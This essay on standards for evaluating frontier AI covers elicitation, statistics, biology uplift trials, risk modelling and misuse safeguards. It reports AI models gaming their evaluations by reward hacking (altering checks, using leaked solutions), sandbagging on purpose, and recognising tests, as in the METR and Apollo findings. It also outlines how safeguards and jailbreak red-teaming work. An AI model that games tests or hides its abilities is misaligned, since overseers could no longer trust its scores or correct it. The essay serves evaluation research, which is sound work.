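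Evaluators need to record how the model was run as well as the prompt. The Network's list includes how much reasoning the model may do, which company serves it and the state of its safeguards. A provider may unknowingly give testers a weaker model by compressing it or allowing it less context. Refusals can also lower a score, as they can under xAI's criterion, so OpenAI says reports should state how many results refusals affected.

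OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. This is a reasonable minimum, because users are likely to have Codex. Limiting evaluators to Codex would be a poor rule, though, because OpenAI would then largely control how hard anyone could test its models.

### Keeping the final tasks separate

Good elicitation takes trial and error, but reporting only the best result can overstate a model's capability. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on every task in a set of 43, whichever prompt the testers use. If they try 20 prompts on the same tasks and report the best result, that result will average about 74% through luck alone.

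To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping sets. Testers first use two to five tasks to explore the model's behaviour. They then refine prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items. They keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score and should not look at them while tuning. The Network calls failure to keep these data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

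Reserving a final set of tasks is difficult for small benchmarks. A benchmark with 43 tasks would have only about 9 to 13 in its final set, too few for a useful estimate. The Network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning items matters more. For a dangerous-capability test, it would make sense for a standard to specify a minimum size for the final set instead of a percentage. If that set needed 43 tasks and made up a quarter of the total, the benchmark would need 172. Building that many realistic tasks with expert help could take months, so evaluators will be tempted to tune on the final tasks.

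### Scoring and the treatment of cheating

Some tasks have an obvious answer that a program can check. For others, evaluators often use a second AI model as a judge, with written criteria for each mark. The Network requires them to check a sample of the judge's marks against human marks. It also asks them to keep full records of the model's answers and the judge's marking, along with the model version and settings. Without these records, nobody can later tell whether a surprising score came from the model or the marking.

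Marking errors can also distort conclusions that seem to have little to do with accuracy. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, describes errors in the answers to a customer-service benchmark. An agent that confidently solved a task would look overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks without known errors, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success.

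Cheating is a bigger problem for tests of highly capable models. A model may find the answer online or in a solution file left in the test environment, or it may change the checks that decide whether it has succeeded. Developers often call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the intended work. NIST advises evaluators to check the records for cheating, close loopholes in the tasks, state the rules clearly in prompts and standardise what an agent may do.

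METR's time-horizon measurements show how much the scoring rule can matter. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated a horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting them.

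The gap was much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June 2026 post, METR gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR had warned the month before that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are hard to interpret. The three figures still show that two evaluators could run the same tests, observe the same behavior and publish very different results because they scored cheating differently.

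Counting every cheat as an ordinary failure may not be cautious when the result informs a safety decision. It may be right when testers want to know whether a model can write a certain program, because deleting the checks doesn't produce the program. But a model that finds an unexpected way around a computer system may be showing the ability that a cyber evaluation should detect. Cheating also shows that the model will break rules under some conditions, which matters for loss of control. A standard should therefore require testers to describe the cheating and report the score under each reasonable rule for counting it, and should specify in advance which score to compare with the threshold.

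### What zero successes can establish

In its draft, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists uncertainty estimates among the points on which the Network's members agree. These estimates are simple to calculate, so evaluators have little excuse for omitting them.

Suppose a model fails all *n* attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability is 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/*n* for large *n*, which is why the earlier limit of 1 in 100 required 300 failed attempts.

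| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 new attempts, if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | About 1% | About 63% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10% |

The last column matters if an attacker can retry. A result of 30 failures and no successes is still compatible with a model that would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts, so a laboratory that reports it hasn't shown that the model can't do the task.

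In some areas of cybersecurity, attackers can retry easily because they see at once whether an attempt worked. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If each attempt costs $50 and 1% of them succeed, a success costs $5,000 on average, which many criminal groups could afford. In biology, a failed attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, so a 1% success rate would be much less useful to an attacker.

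Scores in the middle of the range are uncertain too. Suppose a model completes 26 of 43 tasks, or about 60%. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which here is about 7.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of roughly plus or minus 15 points, so the result is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 75%. Testers could not tell with that confidence whether the true rate was above or below a threshold of 50% or 70%. For a margin of 5 points, they would need about 370 tasks.

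The margin would be even wider for the final set of 9 to 13 tasks from the earlier example, between 27 and 32 points at a 60% score.

### When the attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If testers make 10 attempts at each of 30 tasks, they have 300 attempts but may have much less evidence than 300 independent attempts would give. In the extreme case, a model either always succeeds at a task or always fails, so repeating a task adds nothing and 300 failures give only as much evidence as 30. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the model can do is then about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent failures would give.

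A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how similar the results within a task are, from 0 to 1. With 10 attempts per task and a ρ of 0.5, 300 attempts carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. The 3/*n* rule then gives a rough upper bound of 5.5%.

A single run of a capability test can be misleading. Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs for each task, and the same agent often produced different results on the same task under identical conditions. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports these results and recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement and tell evaluators to report how much the results vary from run to run.

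Their main concern is reliability, which improved only marginally in the models they studied even as accuracy rose. That finding should worry a company that wants an agent to handle refunds. But low reliability limits misuse less than it might seem to, because an attacker with time to retry can still use a model that succeeds unpredictably one time in ten.

Task results are also not independent when one cause affects many of them. A missing file or a badly worded instruction could make a model fail 100 tasks, and no confidence interval would reveal the problem. The same applies if every task involves the same kind of software or can be solved with the same approach.

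Doing well on these particular tasks is also different from doing well on others like them. NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, published in February 2026, treats accuracy on a benchmark and "generalized accuracy", which extends to the wider population of similar tasks, as separate quantities that need separate calculations. It uses statistical models to estimate how much variation comes from different sources and how difficult each item is, and demonstrates them on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. Generalized accuracy matters more for catastrophic risk, because attackers won't restrict themselves to the test's tasks. But if the tasks were chosen for convenience, no statistical model can make them representative of the attacks people would really try.

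NIST's last practice is to report qualified claims, such as "The model failed all 30 tasks with this harness and this budget, so its success rate on similar tasks is probably below 10%", rather than "The model cannot carry out cyberattacks".

### What the Network leaves out

The Network's guidance covers only existing automated evaluations, mainly of capabilities. It does not cover how to build new tests or how to interpret the results, and it leaves out several kinds of test that matter for catastrophic risk.

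| Excluded test | What it measures | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Whether a model can use tools to complete long tasks | A serious cyberattack or an escape from human control would require many steps |
| Safeguard | Whether people can get past a model's protections | A dangerous ability does more harm if anyone can reach it |
| Propensity | How a model tends to behave | A model can be able to deceive its operators without tending to do so, or the reverse |
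| Uplift | How much a model helps people compared with their other resources | The usual thresholds for biological weapons concern this help |

The Network also excludes expert assessments of whether a model can perform specialised work at a professional level. The remaining tests are useful for checking whether a model has enough knowledge to justify more expensive tests. They can't by themselves establish that a highly capable model is safe, because the main catastrophic threats all involve more than answering benchmark questions.

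The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them. It says many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to other guidance, including NIST's draft and METR's example protocol. The Box Commons praises NIST's draft for covering the software around an agent, the agent's budget and the conditions for stopping it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces that the Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

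A law or company policy that required only "compliance with international best practice" could, for now, be satisfied by good benchmark tests, even though the most important evidence has no comparable standard. It would be better to name the missing kinds of test and require them separately, even if the first rules for them were rough. The Box Commons adds that NIST's draft gives no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. This omission is serious when developers can change the model or its harness after the test.

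### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

If a model completes a difficult task without cheating or remembering the answer, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, too small a budget or a poor harness. A high score can also mislead, but reviewers can look for traces of the likely faults, such as a copied answer or an altered check. A low score is harder to check because the test leaves no trace of what the model could have done with a better harness.

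Suppose that, based on what is known before a test, a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in only 60% of models that have it, and 5% of models without it pass by chance. A pass raises the 50% probability to about 92%, but a failure lowers it only to about 30%.

Suppose better elicitation raises the detection rate to 95%, with the same rate of flukes. The probability that the model has the capability is then 95% if it passes, hardly more than before, and only 5% if it fails. Good elicitation therefore mainly makes low scores more believable, and a developer that wants credit for a low score should have to supply evidence of its elicitation effort.

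Developers have an incentive to stop elicitation early, because although each extra week makes a reassuring result more convincing, it also makes that result less likely. A company under pressure to release a model could stop early without falsifying anything. A standard could counter this by requiring a minimum effort, or by treating a score as inconclusive if it was still rising when the testers stopped.

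A model may also cause error by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example because a good result would conflict with something it is trying to achieve. Ordinary elicitation assumes that testers only need to find a good way of asking, but a sandbagging model may fail a task it can do, whatever the prompt. Careful statistics don't help, because a model that deliberately fails 3,000 times produces the same results as one that can't do the task.

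### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging usually requires a model to suspect that it is being tested. Recognition alone does not make a capability score wrong, since a model that recognises a test and still completes the task has shown that it can do the task. Recognition is more damaging to propensity tests, which are meant to measure how a model would behave when it believes the situation is real.

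OpenAI reports that the research group Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo gave the model a reason to do so by suggesting that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a task about strategic deception. Taken alone, these scores showed little sign of sandbagging.

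Apollo also examined the model's reasoning traces, the written record of its intermediate steps. Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, and in 0% of the comparison samples.

That contrast suggests that the threat itself revealed to the model that it was being tested. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it had no tendency to sandbag, or because it suspected that someone was checking for sandbagging. The test can't easily separate these explanations. The 52% also comes from one evaluation of one model and depends on how reviewers judged the reasoning, so it isn't a general rate at which frontier models recognise tests.

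The Network points out that a model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test, and that measuring unspoken recognition remains an open research problem. The Network asks evaluators to report any recognition the model expresses and discuss how this might affect the result's validity. It also suggests using other AI models to search large numbers of records for signs of recognition, and checking a sample of their findings against human judgements.

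A standard could make those suggestions firmer by requiring evaluators to check every important test for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and to publish the recognition rate and detection method next to the score. Evaluators could also run matched versions of a task, with and without cues that suggest a test, and report whether the model's behaviour changed. Outside evaluators would need access to reasoning traces for this, which METR and Apollo have used in their evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

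The standard would also need to prevent developers from using a low score as proof that a model is below a threshold if the model often recognises the test. The developer could instead redesign the test, find other evidence or apply the safeguards that a higher score would require. Simply capping the rate of recognition would work less well, because it would reward developers whose models don't say they suspect a test, even when they do.

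## From test scores to harm in the world

Even a capability test with none of these faults can't show how much harm a model would cause. Harm also depends on whether people can get useful help from the model, physically carry out its advice and obtain the materials, and on how many of them try. In biology, the gap between a model's test scores and what people can do with its help can be wide. By mid-2025, leading models had outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that most novices who worked with such models for eight weeks could not finish the laboratory work they were set.

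Researchers use three kinds of evidence to connect test scores to harm in the world. A controlled uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task when they have the model. A quantitative risk model combines that result with other numbers, such as how many people would attempt an attack, to estimate the harm. Structured expert judgement supplies the numbers that nobody can measure. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several sources of evidence for biology because a single evaluation is rarely enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also calls the step from test performance to risk an open question.

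### Designing an uplift trial

An uplift trial usually works like a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign people to a group with the model or a control group without it, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the model and not, for example, to more motivated people choosing to use it.

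Participants in an uplift study should resemble the people who might cause harm, but researchers can't recruit terrorists. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one. The interviewees described relying on students, professionals or specialists, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Participants' skill with AI also matters. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

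The control group needs a realistic set of other resources and must not use the model. Enforcing the second condition is harder than in medicine, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, while patients can rarely get an experimental drug on their own. If the control group secretly uses AI, the two groups become more alike and the trial understates the uplift.

The task in an uplift study has to be a harmless stand-in for part of an attack, and it usually covers only one route. As one interviewee pointed out, finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on other routes. Researchers also need to decide what counts as success before they see any results.

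*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the non-profit research organisation RAND, is an early attempt at common guidance for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI). RAND wrote it partly for developers that must meet the EU AI Act's evaluation requirements. Like the EU Code, it aims for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It divides an evaluation into design, implementation, execution and documentation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further, with 33 guidelines specifically for trials. The table uses RAND's four stages to organise some of that paper's requirements, along with practices that Paskov and colleagues collected.

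| Stage | Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Name the decision that the trial should inform, and register the main outcome, sample size and analysis in advance | Researchers can pick the most striking result afterwards |
| Implementation | Measure participants' skill with AI, balance it between the groups and fix the model version | A difference in skill looks like an effect of the model |
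| Execution | Block and monitor AI use in the control group, and don't tell the markers who had the model | The groups become more alike, or the markers' expectations affect the results |
| Documentation | Report the model version, the time allowed and the size of the effect with its uncertainty | Outsiders can't interpret the result or compare it with others |

A shared standard would first have to define uplift. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while UK AISI ties it to harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no people involved.

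Documentation is currently the weakest stage. Another interviewee complained that developers' published reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

### A trial with 153 novices

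Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions.

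The five tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. After a basic exercise in measuring liquids, participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The main outcome was whether someone completed the three middle tasks, which formed the core sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

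The model group could use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and only four of its members admitted to using them occasionally. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

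In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The results show no sign of a large benefit from the models, and a difference of one person is not evidence that the models hindered people.

Some other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out people who dropped out and is one of several the researchers made. It would also fail the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims. More persuasively, the model group was ahead at 21 of the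 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Language models probably helped a little, but this analysis can't rule out that they hindered people slightly or doubled their chance of success.

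Participants' records suggest why the help was limited. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and novices would have struggled to notice these errors. Four in ten members of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

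### Why the trial doesn't rule out uplift

The trial was too small for such low success rates. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Effect Size and Evaluation*, a US government guide, lists sample size and the base rate among the things that determine it. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

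*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two groups. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power *z*₂ is 0.84. If a model doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 355 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Hong and colleagues had groups of 77 and 76 people and used a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement and would need about 280 people per group.

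The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

Small trials are common. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. If a trial of that size had two equal groups and a 6% success rate without AI, it would reliably detect a rise only if the rate reached about 25%. A developer could run such a trial honestly, find no significant difference and report that its model gives no meaningful uplift, even if the model had tripled people's chances of success.

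A standard should therefore require a comparison between the threshold and the largest uplift consistent with the results. In Hong and colleagues' main comparison, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, this result would be inconclusive, and a developer would need a larger trial.

The 0.005 threshold in *Principles and Guidelines* makes false alarms rarer, but it doesn't solve the opposite problem of missing a real effect. With that threshold, detecting the rise from 6% to 12% would take about 600 people per group. The threshold may be right for a claim in a scientific journal, but when the decision is whether to add safeguards, missing a real effect is usually worse than a false alarm.

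Studying hundreds of novices in a laboratory for eight weeks would be very expensive. Researchers can learn more from fewer people by tracking intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, or by choosing tasks that more people finish. Both methods make the study somewhat less realistic, because progress through the early steps matters only if it leads to a finished product.

### How the result ages

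The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while it was running, so participants had them for only the last weeks. Both were more than a year old by October 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

Better models could correct the wrong DNA sequences that held participants back. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology tools had already reduced such errors. Uplift could also rise because people are getting better at using AI, and developers can connect models to laboratory equipment or build interfaces for beginners.

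A reassuring result goes out of date faster than a worrying one. If a 2025 model clearly helped novices, its successors would probably help them at least as much, but a regulator can infer much less about a 2026 model from a finding that a 2025 model gave little uplift. Repeating the trial for every release is impractical because each repeat needs new participants. A standard could instead give reassuring results an expiry date. It could also require a new trial when cheaper tests show that a model has improved at the steps where earlier participants failed.

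One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that studies often measure how well people use AI now, but a safety decision depends on how well they will use the model over the next few years. Training participants for weeks instead of hours would bring their skill closer to that of future users.

### Building a quantitative risk model

Even if a trial produces a good estimate of uplift, someone still has to convert it into expected harm to compare it with a risk limit. The following example applies the with-and-without comparison from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to a biological attack. The inputs are invented, except that the increase in the production stage uses a factor of 1.4 borrowed from Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate.

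| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that want to carry out an attack | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Attempts per year** | **5** | **5** |
| Chance of getting the materials | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of producing the weapon | 10% | 14% |
| Chance of using it successfully | 20% | 20% |
| **Chance that an attempt succeeds** | **1%** | **1.4%** |
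| **Successful attacks per year** | **0.05** | **0.07** |

The success rate of an attempt is the product of the three chances. At 5 attempts a year, this gives 0.05 attacks a year without the model and 0.07 with it, so the model adds 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If each attack killed 1,000 people, the model would add 20 expected deaths a year.

If a regulator limits the added risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguards have to cut the added attacks from 0.02 to 0.0001, a reduction of 99.5%. Safeguards that removed 99% would leave twice the permitted risk.

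The requirement depends heavily on the inputs:

| What changes | Attacks added per year | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 99.5% |
| 50 attempts a year instead of 5 | 0.2 | 99.95% |
| 0.5 attempts a year instead of 5 | 0.002 | 95% |
| Chance of producing the weapon rises from 1% to 1.4%, instead of from 10% to 14% | 0.002 | 95% |
| Limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 95% |

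If any of these inputs changes tenfold, so does the share of the added risk that safeguards are allowed to leave. Safeguards that remove 99% of the added risk would pass in three of the five rows and fail in the other two. Nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of ten, so a developer that wants to release a model could choose a defensible figure that lets its safeguards pass. A standard could prevent this by setting the same figures for all developers for inputs that don't depend on the model, such as the number of hostile groups. Governments are also better placed than developers to estimate these inputs.

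The estimate also depends on how many stages of an attack the AI model helps with. The table assumes it helps with only one of three. If it made each stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed, an attempt would succeed 2.7% of the time and the model would add about 0.09 attacks a year, more than four times the table's figure. Applying a trial's result to the wrong stages could therefore cause a larger error than the uncertainty in the trial itself.

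Multiplying the success rates of the stages also assumes that success at one doesn't make success at another more likely, but a capable group will tend to do well throughout. Hong and colleagues allowed for this when they planned their trial. They assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the three core tasks without AI, which multiply to 13%. They also assumed a moderate correlation between success at growing cells and success at producing the virus, which raised the expected completion rate to 18.8%.

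An uplift trial can't measure whether a model would encourage more people to attempt an attack. If the model in the example raised the success rate to 1.4% and also doubled the attempts from 5 to 10 a year, it would add 0.09 attacks a year instead of 0.02. Most of the added risk would then come from the extra attempts, which can't be observed in a laboratory.

In cybersecurity, attempts are far more common and a single success usually does less damage. With 1,000 attempts a year, the same rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.4% would add four successful attacks a year. It would then be important to estimate how often a successful attack becomes a catastrophe, which a model that counted only successful attacks would leave out.

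Any such calculation covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on prompts and connected tools. A risk model is still worth building, because the developer has to state its assumptions and outsiders can then change them. The final number is better understood as an estimate that holds only under those assumptions than as a measurement of the risk.

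### Using and testing expert judgement

Trials can supply a few of the inputs, and records of real incidents can supply others, mainly in cybersecurity. Experts estimate the rest. A structured exercise begins by defining each quantity precisely, such as the number of attempts in the next twelve months by groups without state support. The experts all receive the same evidence, and each privately gives a best estimate and a range. An organiser circulates the estimates and reasoning without names, the experts revise their answers, and the organiser combines them. Anonymity helps because people otherwise tend to defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first.

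Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to check because the events are so rare. But Hong and colleagues' trial provided an unusual chance to test forecasts. In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast how many participants would complete the core sequence.

| Group | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12.0% | 6.6% |
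| Internet and language models | 27.0% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate. Chance could easily explain the forecast error for the internet group, but not the one for the model group. If the model group's true success rate had been 27%, as forecast, a result as low as 4 out of 77 would occur only about once in a million trials. The researchers had assumed even higher rates when planning the trial, which is why it was too small.

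In this case the forecasts overstated the danger, so a company that relied on them would have been too cautious. The next forecasts could err in the other direction, because forecasters who adjust for this result might underestimate a model that is much better than those of 2025. The test also covered a laboratory task with a result due within months, and there is little reason to think people are better at estimating how many groups will attempt a biological attack.

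Experts can also disagree so widely that how their answers are combined matters as much as the answers. Suppose three experts put the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 1%, but the average is 3.7%. If the model makes success 1.4 times as likely and there are 5 attempts a year, it adds an expected 0.02 successful attacks a year using the median and 0.074 using the average. A developer that chose the method after seeing the estimates could pick the median and cut its apparent risk by almost three-quarters.

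A standard could require developers to choose the experts and the method of combining their estimates before the exercise starts, and to publish every estimate with its range and reasoning. Developers should carry the ranges through to the final risk figure, so that a single number doesn't hide wide disagreement. If one expert's estimate would put the model over the limit and another's would not, the experts' reasoning may show what further evidence would settle the matter.

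The standard could also require organisers to test how well calibrated their experts are. Experts are well calibrated if, for example, their 90% ranges contain the true answer about nine times in ten. Nobody can check this for catastrophes, but organisers can ask the same experts to predict results that will arrive soon, such as benchmark scores and the outcomes of uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues report one interviewee's related suggestion that, before a study, researchers ask experts and decision-makers how good a stand-in its task is and record what they think each result would imply. Researchers could then compare those answers with the outcome.

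## How strong safeguards against misuse must be

In the invented example of a biological attack, the safeguards had to remove 99.5% of the risk the model added. Before 2025, developers rarely had to defend such a figure because they said their models lacked dangerous abilities. That year, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to concede that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists with biological attacks. Their case for releasing those models now depends on the safeguards.

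### What each safeguard stops

Developers mostly rely on four kinds of protection. A jailbreak is any technique for getting past them.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals: the model learns to decline harmful requests | Plain requests from people who make little effort | Requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful |
| Input and output filters: separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests and answers | Harmful exchanges that the model would have allowed | Anything outside the filter's subject, since a filter for biology may ignore cyberattacks |
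| Account monitoring: the developer looks for suspicious patterns, bans users and reports the worst to the police | Repeated attempts, and projects spread over many requests | People who open new accounts, or who finish before anyone notices |
| Limits on access: the developer checks identities or admits only approved users | Most attackers, who never reach the model | Approved users who turn out to be malicious |

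Limits on access let a developer offer one model with different safeguards for different users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against cyberattacks and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

Filters also block harmless requests. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous questions but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless questions to stop about 10 dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted this kind of tradeoff with Fable 5 by deliberately blocking many requests that were probably benign. Other developers may loosen their filters when customers complain, so a figure for harmful requests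 blocked means little without the rate of false alarms. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and whether they answer safe ones.

### The Institute's five steps

The closest thing to a shared procedure for judging safeguards is the five-step process that the UK's AI Security Institute set out in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025.

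The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. For example, if a usage policy forbids cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The requirement should name the attackers it covers and the assumptions behind it. A usable standard would also need to specify how much effort by those attackers the safeguards must withstand, because "prevent" is absolute.

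Next, the developer describes its safeguards. The Institute divides them into system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour from the model, access safeguards, which keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective. Protection against theft of the model is outside its scope.

The third step is to gather evidence, which can come from red-teaming (people trying to defeat the safeguards), fixed sets of harmful requests, or automated attacks. The Institute wants third parties either to collect the evidence or to assess evidence the developer has collected.

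The developer then plans how it will reassess the safeguards after release, because new jailbreaks can defeat protections that worked at first. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient only after making that plan, because a developer with excellent test results but no plan for retesting should not pass. The Institute also recommends that developers show their justification to outside reviewers and possibly publish a redacted version.

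The five steps set no minimum level of protection, so two developers could follow all of them and accept very different levels. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would indicate which attackers a given deployment can withstand.

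### From testers' hours to remaining risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. It presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The argument depends on how long it takes people to defeat the safeguards.

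Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to a catastrophe. A paid red team then tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

Each time a tester would have been banned, the developer adds time to their score instead, because testers who keep losing their accounts would find fewer weaknesses. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

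The next step converts those hours into harm. Let *a* be the number of attempted attacks a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to work. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* with the protected model and with no model, and the difference is the added risk. Safeguards reduce this risk by slowing attackers. If an attacker needs *r* requests and would make *Q* a day with an unprotected model, the work takes *r*/*Q* days. Defeating the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, so the attacker needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success.

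In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten people a year start work on an attack, and those who finish have a 5% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed to finish | Share of people who would persist | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Unprotected model | 60 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Protected model | 120 | 10% | 0.05 |

The safeguards cut the added risk from 0.23 attacks a year to 0.03, or by about 87%, which is well short of 99.5%. But if defeating them took 140 days instead of 60, the model would save attackers no time and the added risk would be zero, even though a patient attacker could still beat the safeguards. The most useful idea in the method is that safeguards don't have to be unbreakable if beating them takes more time than the model saves.

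The calculation depends heavily on how long people would keep trying, which experts have to guess. It also assumes that a model doesn't change how many people attempt an attack.

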